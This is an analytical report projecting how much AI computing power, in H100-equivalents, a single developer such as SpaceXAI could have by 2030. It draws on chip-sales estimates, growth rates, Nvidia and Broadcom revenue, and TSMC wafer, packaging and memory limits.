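# How much computing power a single AI developer could have by 2030: projecting from chip shipments, accumulated stock and data-centre construction

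## What is being projected, and in what unit

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, processors built for parallel arithmetic such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Forecasters want to know how much of this computing power, or compute, a single developer could have by about 2030. In July 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X that his company xAI's goal was to have "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute" online within five years. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs* quotes the post and tries to work out what reaching that goal would require.

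Musk was counting computing power, not chips. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and each newer chip has the computing power of several H100s. Fifty million H100s at 700 watts each would draw 35 gigawatts (GW), which explains why Musk also promised much better power efficiency in the post. He did not specify the numerical precision or say whether xAI would own the machines, use them itself, or both. Tom's Hardware assumed 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 1,000 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second). That makes the target 50 zettaFLOP/s, although the article prints "ExaFLOPS", a unit a thousand times smaller.

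He repeated the figure in August 2025 and added "Eventually, billions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk doubles down on goal of 50 million H100-equivalent GPUs*. xAI has since merged into SpaceX and become SpaceXAI, and in September 2026 the press still cited 50 million by 2030 as the company's aim.

A single developer's total matters because it limits how large a model the developer can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model it can deploy. The world total is a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

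### The H100-equivalent

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a quantity of computing power equal to one H100. The difficulty lies in "equal", since chips differ in many respects and a conversion has to pick one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, picks the peak speed at which a chip handles 8-bit numbers, because developers now widely use that format both to run models and to train them:

H100e = number of chips × (8-bit speed of the chip ÷ 8-bit speed of the H100)

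A chip's value in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 teraFLOP/s in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, is therefore 0.66 H100e, and Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3. For a chip that has no 8-bit mode, Epoch uses the 16-bit speed.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, converts by Total Processing Performance (TPP) instead. TPP is a chip's speed in teraFLOP/s multiplied by the bit width of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 teraFLOP/s × 8 bits). US export controls also set thresholds in TPP. The forecast counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, roughly a quarter of an H100's.

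Nvidia's GB200, the Blackwell-generation chip that followed the H100 and H200, has an 8-bit speed of about 5,000 teraFLOP/s. Dividing by the H100's 1,979 gives 2.53 H100e. Its TPP is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000, and dividing by the H100's 15,800 also gives 2.53. Dean's 16-bit figure for this generation, 2,500 teraFLOP/s, gives the same answer. The methods usually agree because a chip can usually process twice as many numbers when they are half as wide.

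The two measures give different values for the GB300, the upgraded Blackwell. Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed by half, to 15,000 teraFLOP/s, and left its 8-bit speed roughly unchanged. TPP calculated from the 4-bit speed is 60,000, or 3.8 H100e, while Epoch, using 8-bit speed, groups the chip with the GB200 and counts each at 2.53 H100e. Epoch publishes in both measures. Its series on price-performance (computing power per dollar of hardware) uses TPP, and its sales database uses 8-bit speed. Dividing a fleet's computing power from the database by a price-performance figure from the series will therefore give a result that is off by about half wherever most of the chips are GB300s.

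Comparing a new chip's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed causes a much larger error. The table shows the calculation for four Nvidia chips, including Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by TPP | Apparent H100e if 4-bit speed is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 1 | no 4-bit mode |
| GB200 | about 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
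| GB300 | about 5,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Rubin | about 17,500 | 8.8 | 8.8 to 12.6, by format | 25 |

The difference between 4-bit and 8-bit counts is large enough to decide whether Musk meets his 2030 target. In August 2026 he told SpaceX staff that the company's data centres would grow from 1.4 GW to 10 GW by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* estimates that the added power would run 2.1 to 2.4 million Rubin GPUs. Those chips equal 53 to 61 million H100e in 4-bit terms, which would pass the target more than two years early, but only 19 to 21 million in 8-bit terms. The larger number has some justification, because an H100 cannot do 4-bit arithmetic and a Rubin GPU has a real advantage when running a 4-bit model. That advantage does not extend to 8-bit or 16-bit work, however, and 4-bit totals are not comparable with Epoch's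 or Dean's.

Two other mistakes can each double an estimate of computing power. The first is to use the "sparse" speeds that Nvidia often quotes, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds, which don't assume this. A July 2025 Tom's Hardware article uses the sparse 16-bit speed for the B300 (the GB300's processor), which is twice the dense speed, and extrapolates from it to claim that some 650,000 of Nvidia's future Feynman Ultra GPUs would meet Musk's goal. That number is probably too low by a factor of two or more. The second mistake is to confuse chips with processor dies, since "GPU" can mean either. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, and when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of six million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, he was counting dies. Epoch AI reads his statement as three million chips.

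### Rated speed and delivered work

All of these conversions use figures from specification sheets. In practice, a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of its rated arithmetic that goes into the model. Dean assumes 40% for training, so a million H100e with a combined 16-bit rating of 10²¹ operations a second would contribute about 4 × 10²⁰. Utilisation varies between chips and tasks, mostly because of memory and networking, so it does not always cancel out when they are compared.

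Memory matters most when a model is producing text, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters and the stored conversation. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. It counts as exactly 1 H100e, although it can serve more users.

Epoch responded to this problem in November 2026 with an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with a long history in memory. The modelled request has 262,000 tokens (word fragments) already stored and about 1,000 new ones to process. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the results. One GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, but about 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. Between the second quarters of 2025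 and 2026, the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold for agentic work (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) and 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit speed.

For this kind of work, H100e understated the gain from Blackwell but will overstate the gain from Rubin. The index puts Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, at 2.2 times per chip, whereas 8-bit speed rises about 3.5 times. The index models the hardware's potential, and when Epoch checked it against a real system, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

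Networking affects how well chips work together. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 on one large model, and credits part of the gain to the fast links that join 72 GPUs into one unit. This figure is a vendor's best case and is per megawatt rather than per chip, but faster links do help chips work together. Software and layout also matter. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes systems in which one group of GPUs handles the memory-heavy phase of a request and another the arithmetic-heavy phase, which raises utilisation without changing rated speed. A projection in H100e therefore measures rated capacity, and estimating how many models that capacity could train or how many users it could serve requires separate assumptions.

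### What the total includes

Shipments are the chips delivered in a period, and the stock is all the chips accumulated up to a date, minus those owners have retired. In Dean's forecast, chipmakers ship 60 million H100e during 2027, and the stock at the end of that year is 100 million. News coverage often confuses the two. In August 2025, Tom's Hardware compared the roughly 200,000 GPUs xAI was then running, which are a stock, with the 10 million a year that Musk's goal of 50 million in five years seemed to require, which are annual deliveries. Dividing the 50 million evenly over five years is also misleading. When shipments grow this fast, the last two years' deliveries make up most of the stock, so a developer on course for 50 million in 2030 could still look far behind in 2028.

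In its sales database, Epoch tries to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, but many of them sit for weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. Epoch put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of those were operational; if it takes two, about 12 million were. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million would be 8.5% of the chips sold, and 11% or 14% of those operational, depending on the installation time. Musk said "online", so his target refers to operational chips.

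The computing power a developer owns can differ from what it uses, because developers rent. OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on machines owned by cloud companies, while Google, the largest owner, lets outside customers and its other businesses use much of what it has. SpaceXAI now uses some of its chips and rents out others. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* projects that the company will have 1.44 million GPUs in operation after that expansion, but the total includes the 230,000 at Colossus 1, its first large site in Memphis, which Musk has rented to Anthropic. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports that a single customer, probably Anthropic, supplied about $1.52 billion of the $2.56 billion that SpaceX's AI segment earned in the second quarter of 2026. A measure of the compute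 each developer can use should count rented chips in the tenant's total.

Even when counting only the chips a developer uses, it is not always clear which ones to include. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and the developer may earn money from the chips running those models without being able to use them for research. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%.

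A developer's fleet is all the compute it uses, at every site. A cluster is the part that can work together on one job, at a single site or over a single network. The size of the largest training run depends on the cluster, while the total amount of research and customer service depends on the fleet. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's largest campus, in Indiana, held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips, while Epoch estimated the company's whole fleet at more than a million. Musk's post about 50 million doesn't require a single site, and a company can spread a fleet of that size over a dozen power grids, but Tom's Hardware first treated the figure as one "supercluster" and asked how anyone could power it.

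### The identity behind the projections

With these terms fixed, the quantity to project is the fleet, in H100e of operational compute that one developer uses:

fleet in 2030 = world operational compute in 2030 × the developer's share

This is true by definition, because a share is the fleet divided by the world total. It is useful because there is separate evidence for each factor. Company accounts and chip sales help estimate the world total, and developers' contracts, revenue and disclosed power capacity help estimate the share. Dean's forecast multiplies the two factors. He projects that the world stock will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold a year, so the leader's compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, it would grow some 40-fold, with a factor of about ten from the growing stock and about four from the growing share.

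The two factors are not independent, because a developer that orders enough chips also causes more to be made. Electricity and money can each keep a fleet smaller than chip production and market share would allow. The number of H100e in the fleet multiplied by the power each draws cannot exceed the electricity available to the developer's machines, and the same number multiplied by the yearly cost of each cannot exceed what the developer and its backers will pay.

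Dividing a developer's target by its share of world compute gives the world total that the target implies. A fleet of 50 million H100e implies 500 million worldwide if the developer's share is 10%, 250 million if it is 20%, and 100 million if it is half. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will have more AI compute than everyone else*, Musk also predicts that xAI will have more computing power than all others combined within five years. If xAI had 50 million, the world total would have to be under 100 million, a level that Dean expects it to reach by December 2027. Both of Musk's claims can come true by 2030 only if world compute grows far more slowly than Dean projects, or if xAI ends up well above 50 million.

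## Annual chip shipments and their growth

The world total grows by whatever chipmakers ship each year. They publish their revenue but rarely say how many chips they have sold, so the best counts are the estimates in Epoch AI's sales database. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese designers, Huawei and Cambricon. The evidence behind the estimates, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is much better for some companies than for others.

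### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Epoch starts with the "compute" part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which has made up 80 to 85% of the total in recent years. The rest comes from networking equipment. Some compute revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch counts only 95 to 99% of it as hardware. It then divides the hardware revenue among chip types, mostly by following what Nvidia says when it publishes its results. Nvidia said, for example, that Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. The rest is arithmetic:

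H100e shipped = hardware revenue × the chip's share of it ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion of B300s in the third quarter of 2025, or 541,000 chips at $43,000 each. Each B300 is equivalent to 2.53 H100s, so the total is 1.37 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

Price is the least certain input. Epoch estimates it from press reports and analysts' figures, and puts the B300 at $38,000 to $49,000. Some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia rather than only the GPUs, which raises Nvidia's revenue per chip. Epoch can also introduce errors when it divides revenue among chip types, because it groups the H200 with the cheaper H100 and counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, as zero.

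Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, gave figures that provide a useful check on Epoch's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Using Huang's figures instead would add about 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total at the time.

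The Hopper figures agree partly because Epoch adjusted its price assumptions to make them agree, so the check is not fully independent. In January 2026 Epoch found a bug that had made its Nvidia prices too high. The fix pushed its count of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, and Epoch then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count almost back to where it had been, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The 15% gap for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how large the method's error can be.

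### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Epoch uses the same kind of revenue model for AMD. Google's TPUs need an extra step because Google buys them through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its managers attributed about 65% of that, or $13 billion, to custom accelerators, and Epoch attributes roughly $12 billion to Google.

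Neither company publishes a price per TPU. Epoch therefore estimates what the processor, memory, packaging and other parts cost, and adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. Both margins lie within Epoch's range, and the choice between them changes the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Epoch also has to guess which TPU versions Google bought each quarter. When it revised that mix and the margins in January 2026, the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5% but their estimated computing power rose by 36%, because the new mix contained more of the faster versions.

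The largest known error concerns Amazon. Epoch first estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, based on the size of two data-centre campuses that Anthropic uses. It wrote in a note to its table that it was "relatively confident" the total exceeded 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch cut its estimate by almost half. It is still somewhat unclear whether "landed" means delivered or running. Epoch had not yet included the newer Trainium3.

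For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips (the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely in China) to about 805,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Huawei's share of the world total is small enough that the difference hardly matters here.

The next table adds up Epoch's quarterly estimates as of January 2026, but uses Amazon's own figure for Trainium2 instead of the old one. The data did not yet include Cambricon.

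| Designer | Main evidence | Sold from 2022 to autumn 2025 (million H100e) | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | revenue ÷ price, with some disclosed totals | 11.4 | 66% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue ÷ modelled price | 3.1 | 18% |
| Amazon | disclosed number of Trainium2 chips | 1.1 | 6% |
| AMD | revenue ÷ price | 1.0 | 6% |
| Huawei | analysts' estimates | 0.7 | 4% |

These add up to about 17 million H100e. This is below the 20 million that Epoch AI gives for the end of 2025, mainly because Nvidia's and Google's figures stop around the end of October. Most of Epoch's 90% intervals for a single chip and quarter extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The world total should be more accurate because independent errors partly cancel, but a wrong price assumption shifts every quarter's estimate in the same direction.

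Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If it ended the year at 20 million H100e, chipmakers shipped about 13 million H100e that year. The growth rates below start from that figure.

### Is 3.3x a year a trend?

In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found that shipments had grown 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. The 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x reflects the scatter of the quarterly estimates around the curve. It doesn't account for errors in the estimates, like the one about Trainium2, or for changes in the growth rate over the period.

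It didn't. Epoch has Nvidia data for every year, and comparing the same quarter each year gives a simple test:

| Calendar quarter | Nvidia shipments (H100e) | Growth over a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| Q3 2023 | 343,000 | 4.6x |
| Q3 2024 | 832,000 | 2.4x |
| Q3 2025 | 2,373,000 | 2.9x |

The average over the three years is 3.2x, close to Epoch's rate for the whole industry. Without the first year it is 2.6x.

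The database doesn't cover AMD, Amazon and Huawei until the first quarter of 2024, when they supplied nearly a quarter of the compute sold, so some of the growth recorded then comes from wider coverage. Epoch thinks this has minimal effect on its estimated growth rate, and Nvidia's own average growth of 3.2x supports that view.

A newer edition of Epoch AI's estimate, published on 29 October 2026, treats 2023 separately. It finds that shipments grew roughly 6x that year and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and came mostly from Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next one. Epoch sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations,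 since Nvidia had not yet booked any Rubin sales in the quarter to July 2026, the latest reported when the estimate was published.

For a projection to 2030, 2.5x is a better starting rate than 3.3x, the average that includes 2023, because another surge like that year's would take far more money. Buyers tripled their spending with Nvidia in 2023 by spending about $32 billion more, and tripling it today would take hundreds of billions. Demand for AI could still jump again, for instance because of coding agents, and a long-run rate that leaves out every jump will be too low. But using 3.3x requires a specific reason to expect another surge.

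Epoch's October estimate of a nine-month doubling time refers to the computing power of newly sold chips. The number of chips takes longer to double, because part of the growth in computing power comes from each chip being faster. For example, between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's TPU shipments to Google rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips in the world, and so project growth from about 20 million AI chips to about 200 million by the end of 2028.

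### What Nvidia expects to sell

Nvidia's accounts are more recent than any estimate of chips shipped. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. The Rubin platform earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

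A forecast based only on the largest cloud companies' budgets would have missed much of the growth in Nvidia's data-centre sales. Sales to these "hyperscale" customers grew by 71%, roughly in line with their capital spending. Sales to everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies and industrial firms, grew by 195% and made up 44% of data-centre revenue.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but because the quarter is a week longer, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. The forecast excludes sales of data-centre compute to China. The company raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from about 70% to 75%. Nvidia says that demand exceeds supply, so its revenue depends partly on how much its suppliers can make.

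### Converting spending into H100e

More spending buys more chips, and newer chips usually deliver more computing power per dollar. To a first approximation:

growth in H100e = growth in spending × improvement in price-performance

Epoch usually estimates that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, or 1.3x. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports this with different data, finding that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9x, which is about 1.3x in performance per dollar. At that rate, with 75% more revenue, Nvidia would ship 1.75 × 1.3 = 2.3 times as much compute in fiscal 2028 as in fiscal 2027. The same calculation for the latest quarter, when data-centre revenue was up 110%, gives 2.7x.

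Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a more recent and higher estimate of price-performance growth, an Epoch finding from August 2026 that performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, 75% revenue growth means 2.6 times as much compute. Some of the difference may come from the unit, since Epoch measures price-performance in TPP rather than 8-bit speed.

In any single year, the improvement can be far from either average, because it depends on which chips Nvidia is selling. Epoch's prices make this visible:

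| Chip | Assumed price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 (2025) | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

The B200 provides about 75% more H100e per dollar than the H100. The B300 loses some of that gain because it costs more than the B200 and has the same 8-bit speed. Past shipments follow this pattern. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia was still selling mostly Hopper chips, its compute revenue grew 2.6x and its shipments in H100e grew about 3x, so H100e per dollar rose only about 15%. In 2025, as Blackwell took over, the world's new compute grew 2.7x while hyperscaler spending grew roughly 70%. That implies about 60% more compute per dollar, but the estimate is rough because hyperscalers are not the only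 buyers.

Rubin should again raise the amount of compute each dollar buys. Its 8-bit speed is about 3.5 times the B300's, so even if it cost twice as much, each dollar would buy 1.75 times as many H100e. If Nvidia's sales switched entirely from the B300 to Rubin between one fiscal year and the next, 75% revenue growth would multiply the compute sold by about 3.1. The switch will be more gradual, because Rubin sales began in fiscal 2027 and Blackwell sales continue. Still, growth in fiscal 2028 could easily exceed the 2.3x implied by the historical average, and a slower year could follow.

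Higher chip prices would slow the growth in compute. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71 and 72% in the quarter to January 2027. It plans new prices for fiscal 2028, which should bring the margin back to 72 or 73%, but hasn't said how large the increases will be. Regaining one percentage point of margin would take a price rise of less than 4% if costs stayed the same, or about 24% if costs rose by 20%. If customers paid 10% more than the normal trend, the 2.3x growth in compute would fall to about 2.1x. If price rises cancelled the whole improvement in the chips, a 75% rise in revenue would mean 75% more compute.

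Custom chips could matter more than either. By Epoch's figures, a dollar spent on TPUv7s buys about three times as many H100e as a dollar spent on B300s, largely because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's margin. If custom chips' share of chip spending rose from 10% to 20%, the same budget would buy about 18% more H100e. The real gain is probably smaller, because the TPU price covers only the chip module while Nvidia's revenue includes some server parts, and because outside customers such as Anthropic may pay more for a TPU than Google does.

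The shift to custom chips has already begun. Broadcom's AI chip revenue grew by 221% to $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice Nvidia's growth rate on a much smaller base. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects $21.7 billion in the following quarter and said the AI business might double next year. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has started production shipments of Google's TPU 8i and begun shipping a chip for OpenAI. Tan, who has a commercial interest in the 8i, claims that it matches or beats a Rubin GPU. As spending moves to custom chips, Nvidia's revenue becomes a poorer guide to the world total, and more of the estimate depends on Epoch's weaker methods.

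### Shipments in 2030

Chip shipments were about 13 million H100e in 2025, and small differences in their annual growth rate lead to very large differences in shipments by 2030. The last column shows how much chip spending would have to grow over the same five years if price-performance improves by 1.3x a year.

| Growth from 2025 to 2030 | Shipments in 2030 (H100e) | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
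| 3.3x a year | 5.1 billion | 105x |
| 2.5x a year | 1.3 billion | 26x |
| 2.3x a year (75% more spending each year) | 0.8 billion | 16x |
| 2.5x in 2026, 2.3x in 2027, then flat spending | 0.16 billion | 3.4x |

The growth in the top row is unaffordable unless AI transforms the economy first. Nvidia earned $111 billion from compute in the nine months to October 2025, and 105 times that would be nearly $12 trillion, about a tenth of world output. Even growth of 2.5x a year would take this revenue to $2.9 trillion. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, less spending would be needed, but the 3.3x rate would still require spending to rise 53-fold.

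The near term is less uncertain. The AI 2027 compute forecast of 60 million H100e shipped in 2027 requires growth of only about 2.15x a year from 2025. Recent growth has been faster, and Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 implies roughly 2.3x even at the historical rate of improvement. Company guidance ends in January 2028, and most of the difference between the lower rows comes from the years after that.

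A developer that wants 50 million H100e would have to buy about 4% of the chips shipped in 2030 if growth stays at 2.5x, but nearly a third of them if spending levels off after 2027.

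## Limits on chip production: wafers, packaging and memory

Shipments can keep growing at 2.5x a year only if factories can make the chips. In August 2026 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had based its forecast of 70% revenue growth for fiscal 2028 on supply rather than demand (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia later raised the forecast to 75%, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

### From wafer to finished chip

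Nvidia's B300 begins as a silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by Nvidia, Apple, AMD and many others. TSMC prints processor dies on the wafer and cuts them out, and each B300 needs two. TSMC makes these dies with its 5-nanometre (5 nm) family of processes, which is older than its 3 nm and 2 nm processes and fits fewer transistors into the same area. A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 and provides dozens of usable dies, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's component data.

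TSMC then joins the dies to their memory in a packaging process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose wiring is much denser than conventional packaging allows. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. If the packaging fails, both the dies and the memory are lost. Epoch assumes that TSMC finishes the wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the sale.

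Leaving aside packaging losses, the number of chips that the industry can make is the smallest of three quantities:

- logic wafers × good dies per wafer ÷ dies per chip
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip

### What AI chips used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates what share of each input went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It multiplies the number of chips by the amount each one needs, allows for manufacturing delays and unsold stock, and divides the result by world supply.

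| Input | Main makers | World supply in 2025 | Used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (3 to 5 nm) | TSMC, with about 90% | 3.8 million wafers | about 10% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | 640,000 wafers | about 87% |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion | about 90% |

Another estimate by Epoch AI puts the share of supply used at over 90% for packaging and memory and about 12% for logic. The amounts used are similar in both estimates, but the second divides them by smaller totals because it shifts the supply period further back into 2024, when factories were producing less.

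The bottleneck shifted from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter and 84% in the fourth, after TSMC had expanded it. Memory became scarce, and their share of HBM reached 97% in the fourth quarter. These quarterly figures are rough, and the remaining few percent includes other companies' chips and any error in the estimates, so it may not be spare.

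### Diverting wafers from other products

AI chips already use nearly all the packaging and HBM, so making more of them requires new capacity for both. But about nine-tenths of logic wafers go into phones, PCs, networking equipment and other products, and AI chip designers can get more of these wafers by paying more. Epoch estimates that the components of an H200 cost about $3,480, and Nvidia sold the chip for roughly $25,000, so even a doubling of wafer prices would reduce Nvidia's margin only slightly.

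So far, the four AI chip designers have hardly needed to displace other customers. Epoch's figures imply that their wafer use grew about 2.2x in 2025, from 180,000 to 380,000, while world output rose from 2.5 million to 3.8 million. The designers' extra wafers were only about 15% of that increase. However, Epoch derives output from TSMC's revenue at fixed wafer prices, so any price rises make the growth in output look larger than it was.

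This reserve can run out quickly because AI's use is growing faster than the supply. The table starts from 2025, when AI used 10% of the supply and about 3.4 million wafers went to everything else.

| Yearly growth in AI's wafer use | Yearly growth in wafer supply | AI's share in 2027 | AI's share in 2030 | Left for other products in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65x | 1.25x | 17% | 40% | 7.0 million |
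| 1.65x | 1.15x | 21% | 61% | 3.0 million |
| 2x | 1.25x | 26% | over 100% | none |

In the first row, AI chips could keep growing at 1.65x until 2030 while the supply for other products doubled. In the second, other products would get fewer wafers than in 2025. The scenario in the third row is impossible, so growth would have to slow around 2029.

The move to 3 nm brings the limit on wafer supply closer. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but Rubin uses 3 nm, as Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 already do. The world produced about 1.4 million 3 nm wafers in 2025. If all of that year's AI chips had used 3 nm, they would have needed 27% of those wafers, instead of 10% of the combined 3 nm and 5 nm supply. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers together, although phone makers should free some 3 nm capacity as they move to 2 nm. The CPUs in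 AI servers, which AI agents have made more important, compete for the same wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that advanced logic will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

### TSMC's new fabs

TSMC said in April 2026 that a chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build (TechSoda, *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, 2026). A fab started at the end of 2026 would therefore add little before 2029, so most new wafer capacity until then has to come from projects already under way. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, listed these projects on an October 2026 call, which 张 transcribed in Chinese in *台积电法说会* (2026).

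| Project | Process | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | first half of 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | 3 nm | third quarter of 2027 |
| Another new fab in Tainan | 3 nm | first half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan | 3 nm | 2028 |
| Several phases in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | 2 nm | already producing; capacity to more than double in 2027 |

Wei said that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but is making an exception for 3 nm. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which is quicker than building a fab but reduces 5 nm capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm wafers brought in about $13 billion, or 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue. That was roughly twice as much money as a year earlier, though some of the increase may come from higher prices rather than higher output.

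TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, including packaging plants, compared with the four or five that used to be typical, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It budgeted $60 to 64 billion for capital spending in 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), about 50% more than its 2025 guidance of $40 to 42 billion (Futu, 2025). In the same July call, TSMC added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but said the schedule would depend on the market.

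TSMC hasn't published a budget for 2027. Analysts expect $75 billion on average, and UBS expects $90 billion. The supply of manufacturing equipment may also limit expansion. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, but in October it described equipment supply as tight. It is also discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory, though Wei said TSMC would have to operate any such plant itself.

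### Packaging

TSMC can add packaging capacity faster than wafer capacity. It doesn't publish figures for its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch uses analysts' figures. These put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The analysts expect 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. If capacity rises steadily through the year, TSMC can package about 1.6 times as many wafers in 2026 as in 2025.

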